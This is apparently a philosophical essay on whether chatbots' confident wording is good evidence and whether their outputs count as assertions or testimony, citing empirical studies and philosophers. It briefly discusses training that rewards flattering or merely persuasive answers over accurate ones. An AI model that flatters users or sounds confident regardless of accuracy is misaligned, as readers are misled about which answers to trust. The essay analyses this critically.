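These conditions hold only partly for chatbots. The company behind a chatbot has an interest in true answers, but it can also gain from answers that please users. A model can write "there is no doubt" as easily in a false answer as in a true one. Developers can penalize false confidence in training, although many of the tests they use still reward guessing. Whether confident wording is a good signal therefore depends on how often it occurs in right and in wrong answers.

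### How much a confident phrase should count

Suppose a chatbot has given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and it used the phrase "it is well established that" in 90 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 110 answers with the phrase, 90 are right, so a reader who sees it can raise their estimate that an answer is right from 50% to about 82%. If the phrase had instead appeared in 80 of the wrong answers, 90 of the 170 answers with it would be right, and the estimate would rise only to about 53%. The phrase is weaker evidence in the second case because the chatbot uses it more often when it is wrong, while using it just as often when it is right.

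The general rule is

odds after seeing the phrase = odds before × P(phrase | right) / P(phrase | wrong)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in the first case and 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, in the second. A ratio of 1 means the phrase carries no information. The absence of the phrase also has a likelihood ratio, which in the second case is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. That lowers a probability of 50% to 33%, so the reader learns more from the phrase's absence than from its presence.

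A phrase can often accompany true answers and still be a poor signal. If a chatbot is right about common drug interactions 90% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1 before the user sees the phrase. A phrase with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 raises them to about 10 to 1, or 91%. A user who notices that confident answers are nearly always right might credit the wording, but almost all of that accuracy comes from the chatbot's reliability on the topic.

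### Fluency and expertise

The same reasoning applies to style. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish interactional expertise, command of a field's language, from contributory expertise, the ability to do its work. Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, once answered technical questions about their field well enough that most of the physicists who judged his answers couldn't tell them from a colleague's.

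Magnus points out that people can learn to talk glibly about a subject without understanding it, but that fluency and understanding usually go together to some extent because people pick up facts while they learn to talk like experts. Style is therefore a reasonable but imperfect sign that a writer can be believed. It works much like the degree in Spence's model, because writing like a pharmacologist is easier for someone who knows pharmacology.

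Magnus argues that chatbots break this link. Developers train a model on the writing of experts, so it can produce their style whether or not the content is right. A user who asks about a rare drug gets the same fluent prose as one who asks about ibuprofen. If nearly all of a chatbot's answers are fluent, the likelihood ratio of fluency is close to 1. Magnus concludes that a plausible style is no indication that a chatbot can be trusted, which seems right. Readers therefore need some other reason to believe the answers, though the answers may still be reliable.

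Magnus also holds that expressions of confidence or timidity in a chatbot's output are just parameters, set independently of the claims. If so, "I am sure" would be as uninformative as good grammar. This is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it.

### Expressed confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in those answers after reading its explanations. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured this internal confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability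 it gave to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

The researchers then measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

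| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers of its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were right, but little of it reached the readers. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right, so errors were much more frequent than in ordinary use.

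In a second experiment the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers had spread the wordings evenly over the questions, regardless of whether the answer was right, so "I am sure" had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Telling a model to sound unsure could also make it give bad reasons for doubt. In one physics question two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity afterwards. When told to sound unsure, it suggested that they might be moving in different directions.

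Longer explanations also made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Across the three models, readers of long explanations scored 0.54 on the measure of discrimination, and readers who saw only the answer and a statement of confidence scored 0.57, which is not a meaningful difference. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers used length as a shortcut, and that developers may have made the problem worse by training models on the preferences of raters, who tend to like long, detailed answers.

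The researchers then kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a chatbot that expresses doubt when its probabilities are low. Readers made more accurate estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A patient who gets a doubtful answer about lithium is in a better position, since she can ask a pharmacist.

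In a later experiment, reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of the participants answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

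Magnus is therefore right that developers can set a chatbot's tone independently of its claims, but they don't have to. The models in these experiments are long out of date, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately. The findings about readers will probably hold for longer. People respond to confident wording and length even when neither is informative, so a company could make its chatbot more convincing without making it more accurate. A standard notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes doesn't help readers decide which answers to trust, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike.

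### Human authorship as evidence

Readers also draw conclusions from who, or what, wrote a text. In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that journals should reject papers written by AI because human authorship is "evidence about evidence". Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* sets out the argument. Readers lack the time and expertise to assess every paper's reasons fully, so they need some indication of which papers deserve attention and how far to trust the details. Schwitzgebel holds that an expert's authorship provides that indication, because experts think better than language models and choose words with a sensitivity that they may not be aware of. In his view, an expert who only approves a model's draft doesn't provide the same evidence, since it is easy to accept a word that is only approximately right.

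The argument depends on experts still being better than models, which some readers dispute. Some evidence counts against a general human advantage in prose, though not in philosophy. Hindustan Times' *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)* mentions a blind comparison of two short stories in which readers rated the AI's story as better and more absorbing than the human's. If models came to reason better than most philosophers, human authorship might still be a signal, but it would count against a paper.

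Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that published papers vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the topic longer than any reviewer. Miller accepted this for authors whose work a reader knows and respects, but saw little reason to prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI. He also assumes that reviewers assess the papers themselves. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, Jessica describes the reviews of her submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. An AI-writing detector gave about half of them a score above 50%.

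Eli Alshanetsky agreed that an expert's choice of words is valuable but objected to requiring human authorship, because it can't be publicly verified. Editors would have to rely on pledges and on their own sense of what sounds human, which would favour authors they already trust and undermine anonymous review. Lists of telltale words don't help much because they go out of date. *How to spot AI writing*, an Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that models no longer overuse "delve".

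Detection software has improved, however. Max Noichl estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He ran an open-source detector on nearly 12,000 papers and set its threshold so that it flagged only 1% of those from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. The detector's developers reported that, at that false-alarm rate, it caught 99.7% of AI texts in their own tests, which would give it a likelihood ratio of 99.7. If 12% of papers involve AI, a flag raises the probability for a given paper from 12% to about 93%, so roughly one flagged paper in fourteen is a false alarm. That is accurate enough to estimate a trend, as Noichl intended, but not to reject someone's paper without further evidence. Detectors also have trouble distinguishing papers an AI wrote from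 those it translated or polished, a difference on which Schwitzgebel's argument depends.

Matthew Braham raised a different objection. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, surely the proof would be worth reading. Kris Rhodes replied that the question is whether to read a paper when a computer merely claims to have such a proof, and still answered no. Braham also cited a real case, in which the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, and other mathematicians set to work checking it. But Rhodes pointed out that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be formally checked, so an expert's choice of words would matter much less. Patrick Lin made the related point that philosophy usually has no agreed procedure for checking an answer, and that an opponent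 with a chatbot can produce arguments faster than anyone can reply. Evidence about the author is most useful when readers cannot easily check the text itself. A patient reading about lithium is often in that position, even though a specialist could easily check the claim.

### When papers became cheap to write

A finished research paper used to signal effort, and few people would spend months writing one unless they thought they had something to report. AI has made this signal much easier to produce, and arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, has had to respond. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers a person could produce, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few submitters who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September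 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two more years to reach 40,363.

The server's managers first tried other ways to keep submissions honest. Until January 2026, a newcomer needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, which is harder to get. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension if their paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. The threat deters careless authors, but not those who remove the evidence before submitting.

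On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited every submitter to two papers a month while its staff improve their moderation tools. The limit gives honest authors a reason to send their best work, because each submission uses one of their two monthly places, but it does not make worthless papers harder to write. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. One month's total is weak evidence about the policy, since the number of submitters may have grown and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

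Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit applies to everyone, although a small share of authors causes most of the strain. The limit counts only the person who submits a paper, so a business that sells fake papers can rotate submitters, while a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work has to wait. Avasthi would rather have authors attach a record of their work, including raw data, code and earlier versions, and have software check it. Honest researchers produce most of this record anyway, and it would be hard to fake convincingly for thousands of papers. The proposal therefore meets Spence's condition, but only as long as AI does not make the records as easy to fake as the papers. It would also do less for philosophy, where a paper may have no data behind it and a model can generate earlier drafts as easily as the final one.

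## What assertion requires and whether model outputs qualify

A patient can fairly complain that her pharmacist told her something false, but not that a faulty thermometer did, because a thermometer doesn't assert anything. The same complaint about a chatbot is fair only if the chatbot makes assertions. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model's sentences can be false or unstable even when its words refer to real things, and therefore focuses on assertion, commitment and accountability rather than reference.

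### Asserting, guessing and acting a part

A trainee pharmacist, like an actor, can say the lithium sentence without asserting it. She might be guessing that it is true, reciting it to practise her pronunciation, or supposing it for the sake of an exam question.

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili distinguishes assertions from guesses by the questions a listener may fairly ask. If the trainee says "I guess ibuprofen raises it", a customer can ask what makes her think so, but if the customer asks "Is that true?", she can reply that she doesn't know and was only guessing. A pharmacist who states it outright and is asked the same question has to back up her claim or withdraw it. The question is out of place after a recitation or a line in a play, because the speaker never took responsibility for defending the words. It is also out of place after "I am uttering a sentence", but only because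 the answer is obvious, so Marsili still counts that remark as an assertion.

Chatbots' outputs seem to vary in the same way. If a user asks for a story about a careless doctor, and the doctor in the story says something false about lithium, the false sentence is not an error. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that researchers concerned about hallucination worry about falsehoods presented as facts, which assumes that some outputs present things as facts and others don't.

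It can be hard to tell which outputs these are. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss a GPT model that, when asked about something that made it anxious, described public speaking giving it a racing heart and sweating palms, though it has neither a heart nor palms. On one view they describe, such an output is roleplay, which roughly means behaving like an agent with mental states without having any. The model did this although nobody had asked it to play a human. The lithium sentence might likewise be roleplay, with the model playing a helpful assistant, even though the sentence is true and the patient wants to act on it.

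### Four accounts of assertion

On one account, asserting something means expressing a belief in it. But liars assert things they don't believe, so the account can require only that speakers be able to believe or disbelieve what they say. In *Problems of the Self* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that asserting is tied to deciding whether to say what one believes, so a machine could make assertions only in an impoverished sense. On this account, the chatbot asserts the lithium sentence only if it has beliefs or something close enough to them.

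Robert Stalnaker explained assertion by its effect on a conversation. The people in a conversation take certain things for granted, and he called these the common ground. Let C be the set of possibilities that the common ground leaves open. To assert p is to propose replacing C with

C ∩ p

which contains only the possibilities in C where p is true. When a patient asks about ibuprofen, C includes possibilities in which it can raise lithium levels and others in which it can't. The pharmacist's sentence is a proposal to drop the possibilities in which it can't. If the patient doesn't object, the pharmacist can go on to suggest a different painkiller without explaining why.

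Something similar happens in a chat. The model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so an answer about lithium affects the advice it generates next. But common ground in Stalnaker's sense depends on what each participant accepts and takes the other to accept, and a transcript alone doesn't establish that. Williams and Bayne add that studies up to 2024 found models' reasoning about other people's mental states to be brittle at best. Even with better reasoning, a chatbot could keep perfect track of a conversation without asserting anything. Someone who says "Suppose ibuprofen raises lithium levels" also proposes to narrow C for a while, but doesn't assert that ibuprofen has this effect.

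In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defined assertion by the rule that one must assert p only if one knows p. The rule is supposed to make assertion what it is, as the rules of a game do for the game. A speaker who breaks it is still asserting, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. One of his arguments concerns a lottery. Suppose a friend holds one of a million tickets, and the draw has taken place but nobody has announced the result. The chance that her ticket lost is 99.9999%, yet it would be wrong to tell her flatly that it did. Williamson's explanation is that the speaker doesn't know that the ticket lost.

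Other philosophers have proposed that one should assert only what is true, what one is justified in believing, or what one believes. Three imaginary pharmacists show how these rules differ. Each tells a customer how ibuprofen affects lithium levels. The first says it can raise them, after reading a correct database entry. The second says it lowers them, after consulting an excellent reference book that happens to contain a misprint. The third says it raises them, after guessing so and talking herself into believing it.

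| Assert only what ... | Correct entry | Misprint | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| you know | Keeps the rule | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| is true | Keeps the rule | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| you are justified in believing | Keeps the rule | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| you believe | Keeps the rule | Keeps it | Keeps it |

A chatbot that can't know or believe anything could satisfy only the rule that assertions must be true. If Williamson is right about the lottery, a high rate of correct answers to similar questions might not entitle it to state an answer outright. But these rules cover only assertions, so someone first has to show that they apply to the chatbot. Some philosophers think that a rule applies only to speakers who understand it or intentionally accept it. A weaker condition is that others can penalise the speaker for breaking the rule.

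Penalties are also central to the view that asserting is a kind of commitment. This view goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared asserting something to signing a contract or taking an oath, because the speaker becomes liable to penalties if it is false. According to Marsili, the speaker takes on two responsibilities. She is accountable, meaning others may criticise her or stop relying on her if the claim turns out false. She also has a duty to defend the claim against a fair challenge or take it back, which Marsili calls discursive responsibility.

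Marsili argues that a speaker asserts a claim only if she takes on these responsibilities by explicitly presenting the claim as true. Suppose the director of a drug company signs a form accepting liability for everything in a leaflet, including a sentence about lithium. She may have to defend that sentence, but she did not assert it by signing the form.

A chatbot's sentence has the right form, and if the patient asks whether it is true, the chatbot will usually give reasons or retract it. It is less clear whether the chatbot thereby has a responsibility. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* (2026) distinguishes responding to norms, for example by adjusting an answer after a correction, from owning them, which means treating one's claims as commitments that others can hold one to. Leighton thinks language models respond to norms without owning them. If so, then on the commitment account the chatbot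 has not asserted the sentence about lithium, however well it defends that sentence.

### Functions and sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue from accountability that language models cannot assert. On their account, a speaker can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they serve to represent how things are, and if the agents it deals with can sanction it.

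In this sense, a thing's function depends on what it was selected for. A heart makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood. Pretraining selects a model for predicting the next token, so on this view the outputs of a model with no further training have at most the function of being probable. Such a model could produce the lithium sentence without asserting it. Fine-tuning can change the outputs' function if developers reward correctness or groundedness (how well the supplied documents support an answer). Butlin and Viebahn accept that outputs may then have the function of describing the world.

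Their claim about pretraining is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that predicting text can select for internal states that track facts. A model might have an internal state whose function is to track which drugs raise lithium levels, and still get a lower loss by repeating a student's mistake when the preceding text comes from that student's notes. Their claim about fine-tuning depends on what the developers reward. If raters prefer flattering answers, training gives the outputs the function of pleasing people. A chatbot trained on a mixture of rewards may produce outputs with mixed functions.

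Sanctions are the larger obstacle. According to Williams and Bayne, a speaker is subject to sanctions only if other people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People do keep track of how accurate chatbots are. Raters' judgments also shape a model's later answers, which might count as sensitivity. But Butlin and Viebahn find little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for current models.

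Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the point with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People monitor its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it seems absurd to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button is a sanction. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system could probably have interests of the right kind only if it were conscious or cared about something in itself or its surroundings.

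A person may also have nothing to lose by a particular assertion. A pharmacist on her last day before retirement may know she will never see the patient again and not mind if people think she was careless. If she says that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, she still asserts it. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that they require only the capacity to be sanctioned, and she is someone for whom a loss of credibility could be bad. This answers the objection, but the argument then depends more on what kind of thing the speaker is than on what is at stake in a given conversation.

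Developers can penalise false answers until a model produces fewer of them, but more of this training would not give the model interests. The penalty is a number that an algorithm uses to change the model's weights, much as pressing a button might make a thermometer recalibrate. If a patient loses trust in the model after its release, its weights usually stay the same unless the developers use her complaint in further training.

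Memory makes a chatbot more responsive to its users. If it stores the patient's correction and retrieves it next week, her correction changes how it answers her. But a thermometer could also store a record of every press, so memory alone does not make losing credibility bad for the chatbot.

An agent that works for months towards a goal is a harder case. Suppose a program manages the patient's prescriptions, tries another method when one fails, and loses access to her records if she stops believing what it tells her. It might then try to stay credible, because it could not reach its goal otherwise. If pursuing a goal flexibly is a way of caring about something, then by Butlin and Viebahn's own suggestion the program might be able to assert without being conscious. If caring requires feelings, running for months would make no difference. Their reasons for thinking that chatbots care about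 nothing, given in a paper accepted in April 2024, need re-examining for agents like this one.

It is also unclear who or what would bear a sanction. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, discuss whether the characters that models simulate have minds and are psychologically continuous. They report Jonathan Birch's view that these characters are projections in the user's mind, partly because several models may help simulate a single character. When the patient stops trusting her assistant, the loss might fall on a character, on weights that serve millions of other users, or on a company. The company certainly has interests, but if it bears the loss, perhaps it also made the assertion.

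### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also concludes that present models cannot assert, but argues from what speakers owe each other. Almotahari uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which a speaker gives her word as part of a shared inquiry. The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A cooperative speaker must be capable of discursive respect.
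2. Present language models are not capable of it.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions typically do.
5. Only something that can be a cooperative speaker is able to do this.
6. So present language models can't assert.

"Cooperative" here has Grice's sense. A cooperative speaker fits what she says to the purpose of the conversation and tries to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Discursive respect is a disposition to give the other person's goal in the conversation proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. It does not require admiration. Almotahari takes the underlying idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose example is a boxer who respects an opponent's left hook by taking it into account.

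The argument that models lack discursive respect depends on reciprocity. When two people do something together and one shows the other this kind of respect, the other takes unfair advantage by not returning it. Almotahari imagines asking a stranger at a railway station whether he needs help, then interrupting his answer to say that the question was asked only out of curiosity and to wish him luck. That would be disrespectful. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot's answer is still appearing owes it no apology. If the chatbot had discursive respect for her, she would owe it the same in return, and she does not, so it has no such respect for her.

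This inference assumes that whoever shows discursive respect has a claim to receive it. Almotahari already allows an exception for people talking to small children and pets. An adult can show them respect without being owed any, because their abilities are so different from the adult's. A similar exception might apply to chatbots. A being could always try to answer the patient truthfully and helpfully even if nothing could hurt or offend it. Walking away while it was talking would not wrong it, but its answers would still come from a disposition to get things right for her. Almotahari would deny that this is discursive respect, because a claim to be treated fairly in return is part of the attitude. That may be true of respect between people, but the example of the closed tab shows at most that users have no such duty to chatbots.

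Almotahari also appeals to the charge that models are indifferent to truth, which fits pretraining better than it fits fine-tuning for correct answers.

The claim that passing on knowledge by assertion requires cooperation is also controversial. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words over the same loudspeaker, since passengers learn from both in the same way. Almotahari denies that they learn in the same way. If a passenger discovered that the employee didn't care whether he got to the right gate, he would lose the reason her word had given him to believe the announcement. He might still have independent evidence that her announcements were usually right, but then he would be relying on her as he might on a clock.

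The conclusion applies only to assertion in this technical sense. Almotahari grants that very young children make assertions in the everyday sense, though not in the technical one, and that people may gain knowledge from a model's outputs, perhaps as macaques do from one another's signals. So the patient could learn from the chatbot that ibuprofen can raise her lithium level even if the chatbot didn't assert it in the technical sense.

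### Conversation as make-believe

People ask chatbots questions and then report what they said, which needs explaining if chatbots assert nothing. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that users are engaged in make-believe. The idea comes from Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players of a game should imagine. Children playing with a doll, for example, should imagine a baby. On Mallory's view, a chatbot's text is literally meaningless, but it is a prop in a game where users imagine a character saying meaningful things.

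People can learn about the real world from such games. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. A calculator does not understand numbers, but people treat the marks on its display as answers and can rely on them because the marks correspond systematically to the right results. The patient can likewise learn something about her medicine by imagining that an adviser has told her about lithium, provided that the chatbot's text corresponds to the facts reliably enough.

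Mallory's main argument is that the alternative explanation, that users are deluded, is worse. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as evidence of delusion. Mallory thinks the secretary probably just wanted privacy, as someone might while crying over a play. If she had believed the computer was a person, she should have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, such as those who argue with a social media bot they believe is human, but denies that most are.

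Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar view by asking what a language model represents. Ruyant's answer is a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate, which they define by selecting training text and fine-tuning the model. On this account, a chat is an imagined conversation, and the model helps the user work out how it would go. Anyone who treats its outputs as direct descriptions of the world is misusing it, like someone using a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels.

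However, fictional texts can become real when people adopt them. An engineer's planned bridge is a fiction until somebody builds it, and a generated email becomes a real email when somebody sends it. On this view, a pharmacist who copies the chatbot's sentence about lithium into a letter and signs the letter has asserted that sentence, which explains why the same words can be an assertion in the letter but not in the chat window.

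Ruyant also concludes that a clinic's "AI doctor" deceives patients as much as a chatbot that presents itself as an invented human doctor. Patients would feel deceived by the invented doctor. Ruyant thinks the "AI doctor" is just as deceptive because nobody with a doctor's expertise is handling their case, and the label makes this harder to notice.

Some arguments for Ruyant's version are weak. One is that tokens can't represent things in the world because many are only fragments of words, such as "und", "es" and "ired" in "undesired". But the letters on a package leaflet don't stand for parts of a drug either, and the leaflet is still about the drug. Ruyant also lists factual requirements among those that define the appropriate texts. If developers select for texts that get the facts right, it is hard to see why using the model to learn about lithium must be a misuse.

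Fictionalism in general faces the objection that a warning in a story usually calls for no action. When an actor shouts "Fire!", the audience stays seated, but the patient who reads the chatbot's warning puts the ibuprofen back on the shelf. Mallory can answer that people also act on what they learn from comparing Italy to a boot. But someone who got lost because the comparison was bad would hardly complain that the boot had lied to her, whereas people do complain that chatbots have misinformed them. Those complaints may also be part of the make-believe, but then very little of what people do with chatbots could count against the theory.

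Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts chatbots on a par with calculators. Mallory does say that better chatbots are only more convincing props and that their characters are no more real. Yet a chatbot can explain an answer, respond to an objection and switch between warning and storytelling, and these abilities seem to make it more like a speaker, not just more convincing as one. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a paper on the characters that models adopt, answers part of this worry. It defends the view that describing an assistant in terms of beliefs and wishes is an effective way to predict a model, even though the assistant is a fictional character. That would explain why the fiction is so useful, but it would not show that chatbots and calculators differ in their ability to assert.

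### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne prefer to treat chatbots' abilities as a partial form of the ability to assert. They start from how children learn to talk. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today, she answers "zoo!". She seems to be doing much the same as an older brother who says that they went to the zoo, but she may barely understand what others think, and she has little idea of a reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne call her answer a proto-assertion because it has only some of the features of assertion, or has them to a limited degree. They compare it to the first hesitant steps of a child who can't quite walk.

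They argue that the usual objections to assertion by chatbots show only that chatbots have the features assertion requires in part. A chatbot has never seen red, but neither have people blind from birth, who can still partly understand the word from how others use it. It may not have intentions like an adult's, but its internal states may guide its output in some of the ways intentions do. It can't be fully sanctioned, but people can judge it by their standards and correct it, as they correct a child who calls a rhinoceros in a picture a dinosaur.

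The self-calibrating thermometer looks like a problem for this view, since it also responds to correction. Williams and Bayne reply that it can't defend a reading, explain it or do anything else with words. With each of these abilities an engineer added, they think, it would become less obvious that the thermometer wasn't a proto-asserter. Chatbots are much better than toddlers at defending their statements, but Williams and Bayne find it plausible that toddlers are nearer to full assertion overall.

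Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that speech acts come in degrees. Somebody has either placed a bet or not, and the same seems to hold for promises and assertions. One possible answer is that the ability to perform a speech act can come in degrees even if the act does not. A child learning chess may gradually become able to play, although each move she makes is either legal or not.

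It is harder to decide how to weigh the features. If assertion requires an interest in one's own credibility, as a cheque requires a signature, then having every other feature does not bring a chatbot close to asserting. Williams and Bayne need each feature to count for something even when others are missing. The toddler gives them some support, since she seems to be telling her parent something although losing credibility is not yet bad for her in any robust sense. However, adults already treat her as someone who will later answer for what she says, and nobody has to think of a chatbot that way.

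In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili instead proposes that there are several conceptions of assertion and that a chatbot's outputs satisfy them to different degrees. This would explain why people feel both that chatbots can assert and that they can't. The lithium sentence from a chatbot fine-tuned for correctness presents a claim as true and plausibly has the function of describing the world, but it does not seem to express a commitment that the chatbot itself can answer for.

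Pluralists need a reason to keep all these conceptions. If philosophers are disagreeing about the nature of a single act, at most one of them is right, and listing the verdicts does not show which. Pluralism is more plausible if the word "assertion" serves several purposes. The patient may need to know only whether the chatbot's answers have the function of being true, and how well they perform it, to decide whether to believe the lithium sentence, but she needs somebody who is accountable for a false answer to decide whom to blame. Leighton similarly recommends asking whether a requirement such as Grice's intentions is needed for the purpose at hand. A passer-by can take an absent-mindedly scribbled note that it is raining as information about the weather, whether or not the writer intended to tell anyone.

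Whether model outputs can be assertions therefore depends on a few disputed premises. If offering a sentence with a descriptive function as true is enough for assertion, a chatbot fine-tuned for correctness can assert the lithium sentence. If the speaker must also be open to sanctions, the answer depends on whether a sanction has to be bad for the speaker, and on whether a system without feelings can have anything at stake. Almotahari's argument needs the further premise that a speaker who tries to get things right for others is owed respect. Proto-assertion is a real middle position only if no single missing feature, such as interests, rules out assertion altogether.

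## Whether a source must believe what it says

On a common view, a good source is competent, meaning she knows her subject, and sincere, meaning she says only what she believes. A pharmacist meets both conditions when she tells a patient that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood. A chatbot that gives the same warning may have no beliefs. If so, it can be neither sincere nor insincere, and on this view the patient has no reason to listen to it.

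Some philosophers hold that testimony can only transmit knowledge, never create it, so a hearer can know something from being told it only if the speaker knew it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the appeal of this transmission view to a comparison with memory, since nobody can remember what she never knew. Philosophers usually take knowing something to include believing it, so a source without beliefs would have no knowledge to pass on.

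Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, describe a case that seems to refute the transmission view. Rupert has laryngitis, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet provider and repeats its instructions to him without understanding them. Rupert follows them and fixes the connection. But defenders of the view can answer that Ian isn't testifying, only relaying words as a voicemail recording would. A better counterexample needs a speaker who vouches for what she says without believing it.

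### Reliable words without the matching belief

Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Stella, a devout Christian schoolteacher who believes in creationism. Stella admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that her belief rests on faith alone. She doesn't want to impose her faith on her pupils and thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. So she consults good library books, prepares accurate notes and tells the class that modern humans evolved from Homo erectus. The children believe her and seem to know this as well as they would if she accepted evolution, even though Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

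In another case, from Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008), the speaker's beliefs are unreliable as well. A brain injury has left Bertha with a compulsion to lie about the wild animals she sees. Her surgeon can't cure it, so he creates a second lesion that makes her mistake one animal for another in a way that offsets her lies. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, and then she lies and says it was a deer. Bertha is neither competent nor sincere, but what she says about animals is nearly always true. Lackey concludes that a speaker can be a reliable source without being a reliable believer.

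Paul Faulkner accepts that Stella's pupils know about Homo erectus, but he holds that their knowledge comes from the biologists whose findings reached her through books, not from her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* give the version of the transmission view that fits this reply, on which only the first speaker in a chain has to know, and has to know by some means other than testimony. If training text counts as part of such a chain, the chatbot's sentence about lithium meets this condition, because doctors who measured patients' blood knew it was true.

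Carter and Nickel answer with a chain of testimony in which no source believes the claim. A religious physicist observes a particle whose existence would disprove one of his religious tenets. A journal sends his paper to two referees who hold the same tenet, and both repeat the experiment with the same result. None of the three gives up the tenet or believes in the particle. Stella, who now teaches physics, tells her class that the particle exists, though she doesn't believe in it either. It is hard to imagine three physicists disbelieving their own results, but the argument only requires the case to be possible. A chatbot could provide a more ordinary example. Suppose a model combined findings about two rare drugs and correctly warned a patient of an interaction that nobody had noticed. If she could know about the interaction from that warning, her knowledge would not come from anyone who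 already had it.

Robert Audi objects that Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or not. If the children rely on her word alone, they are merely lucky that the school requires the truth. If they also have reason to think that the school would require only truths, they know, but not from testimony alone. Carter and Nickel avoid this objection by having Stella choose the material for an elective course herself. A chatbot is harder to defend against it, because the company that deploys the chatbot can change its instructions overnight.

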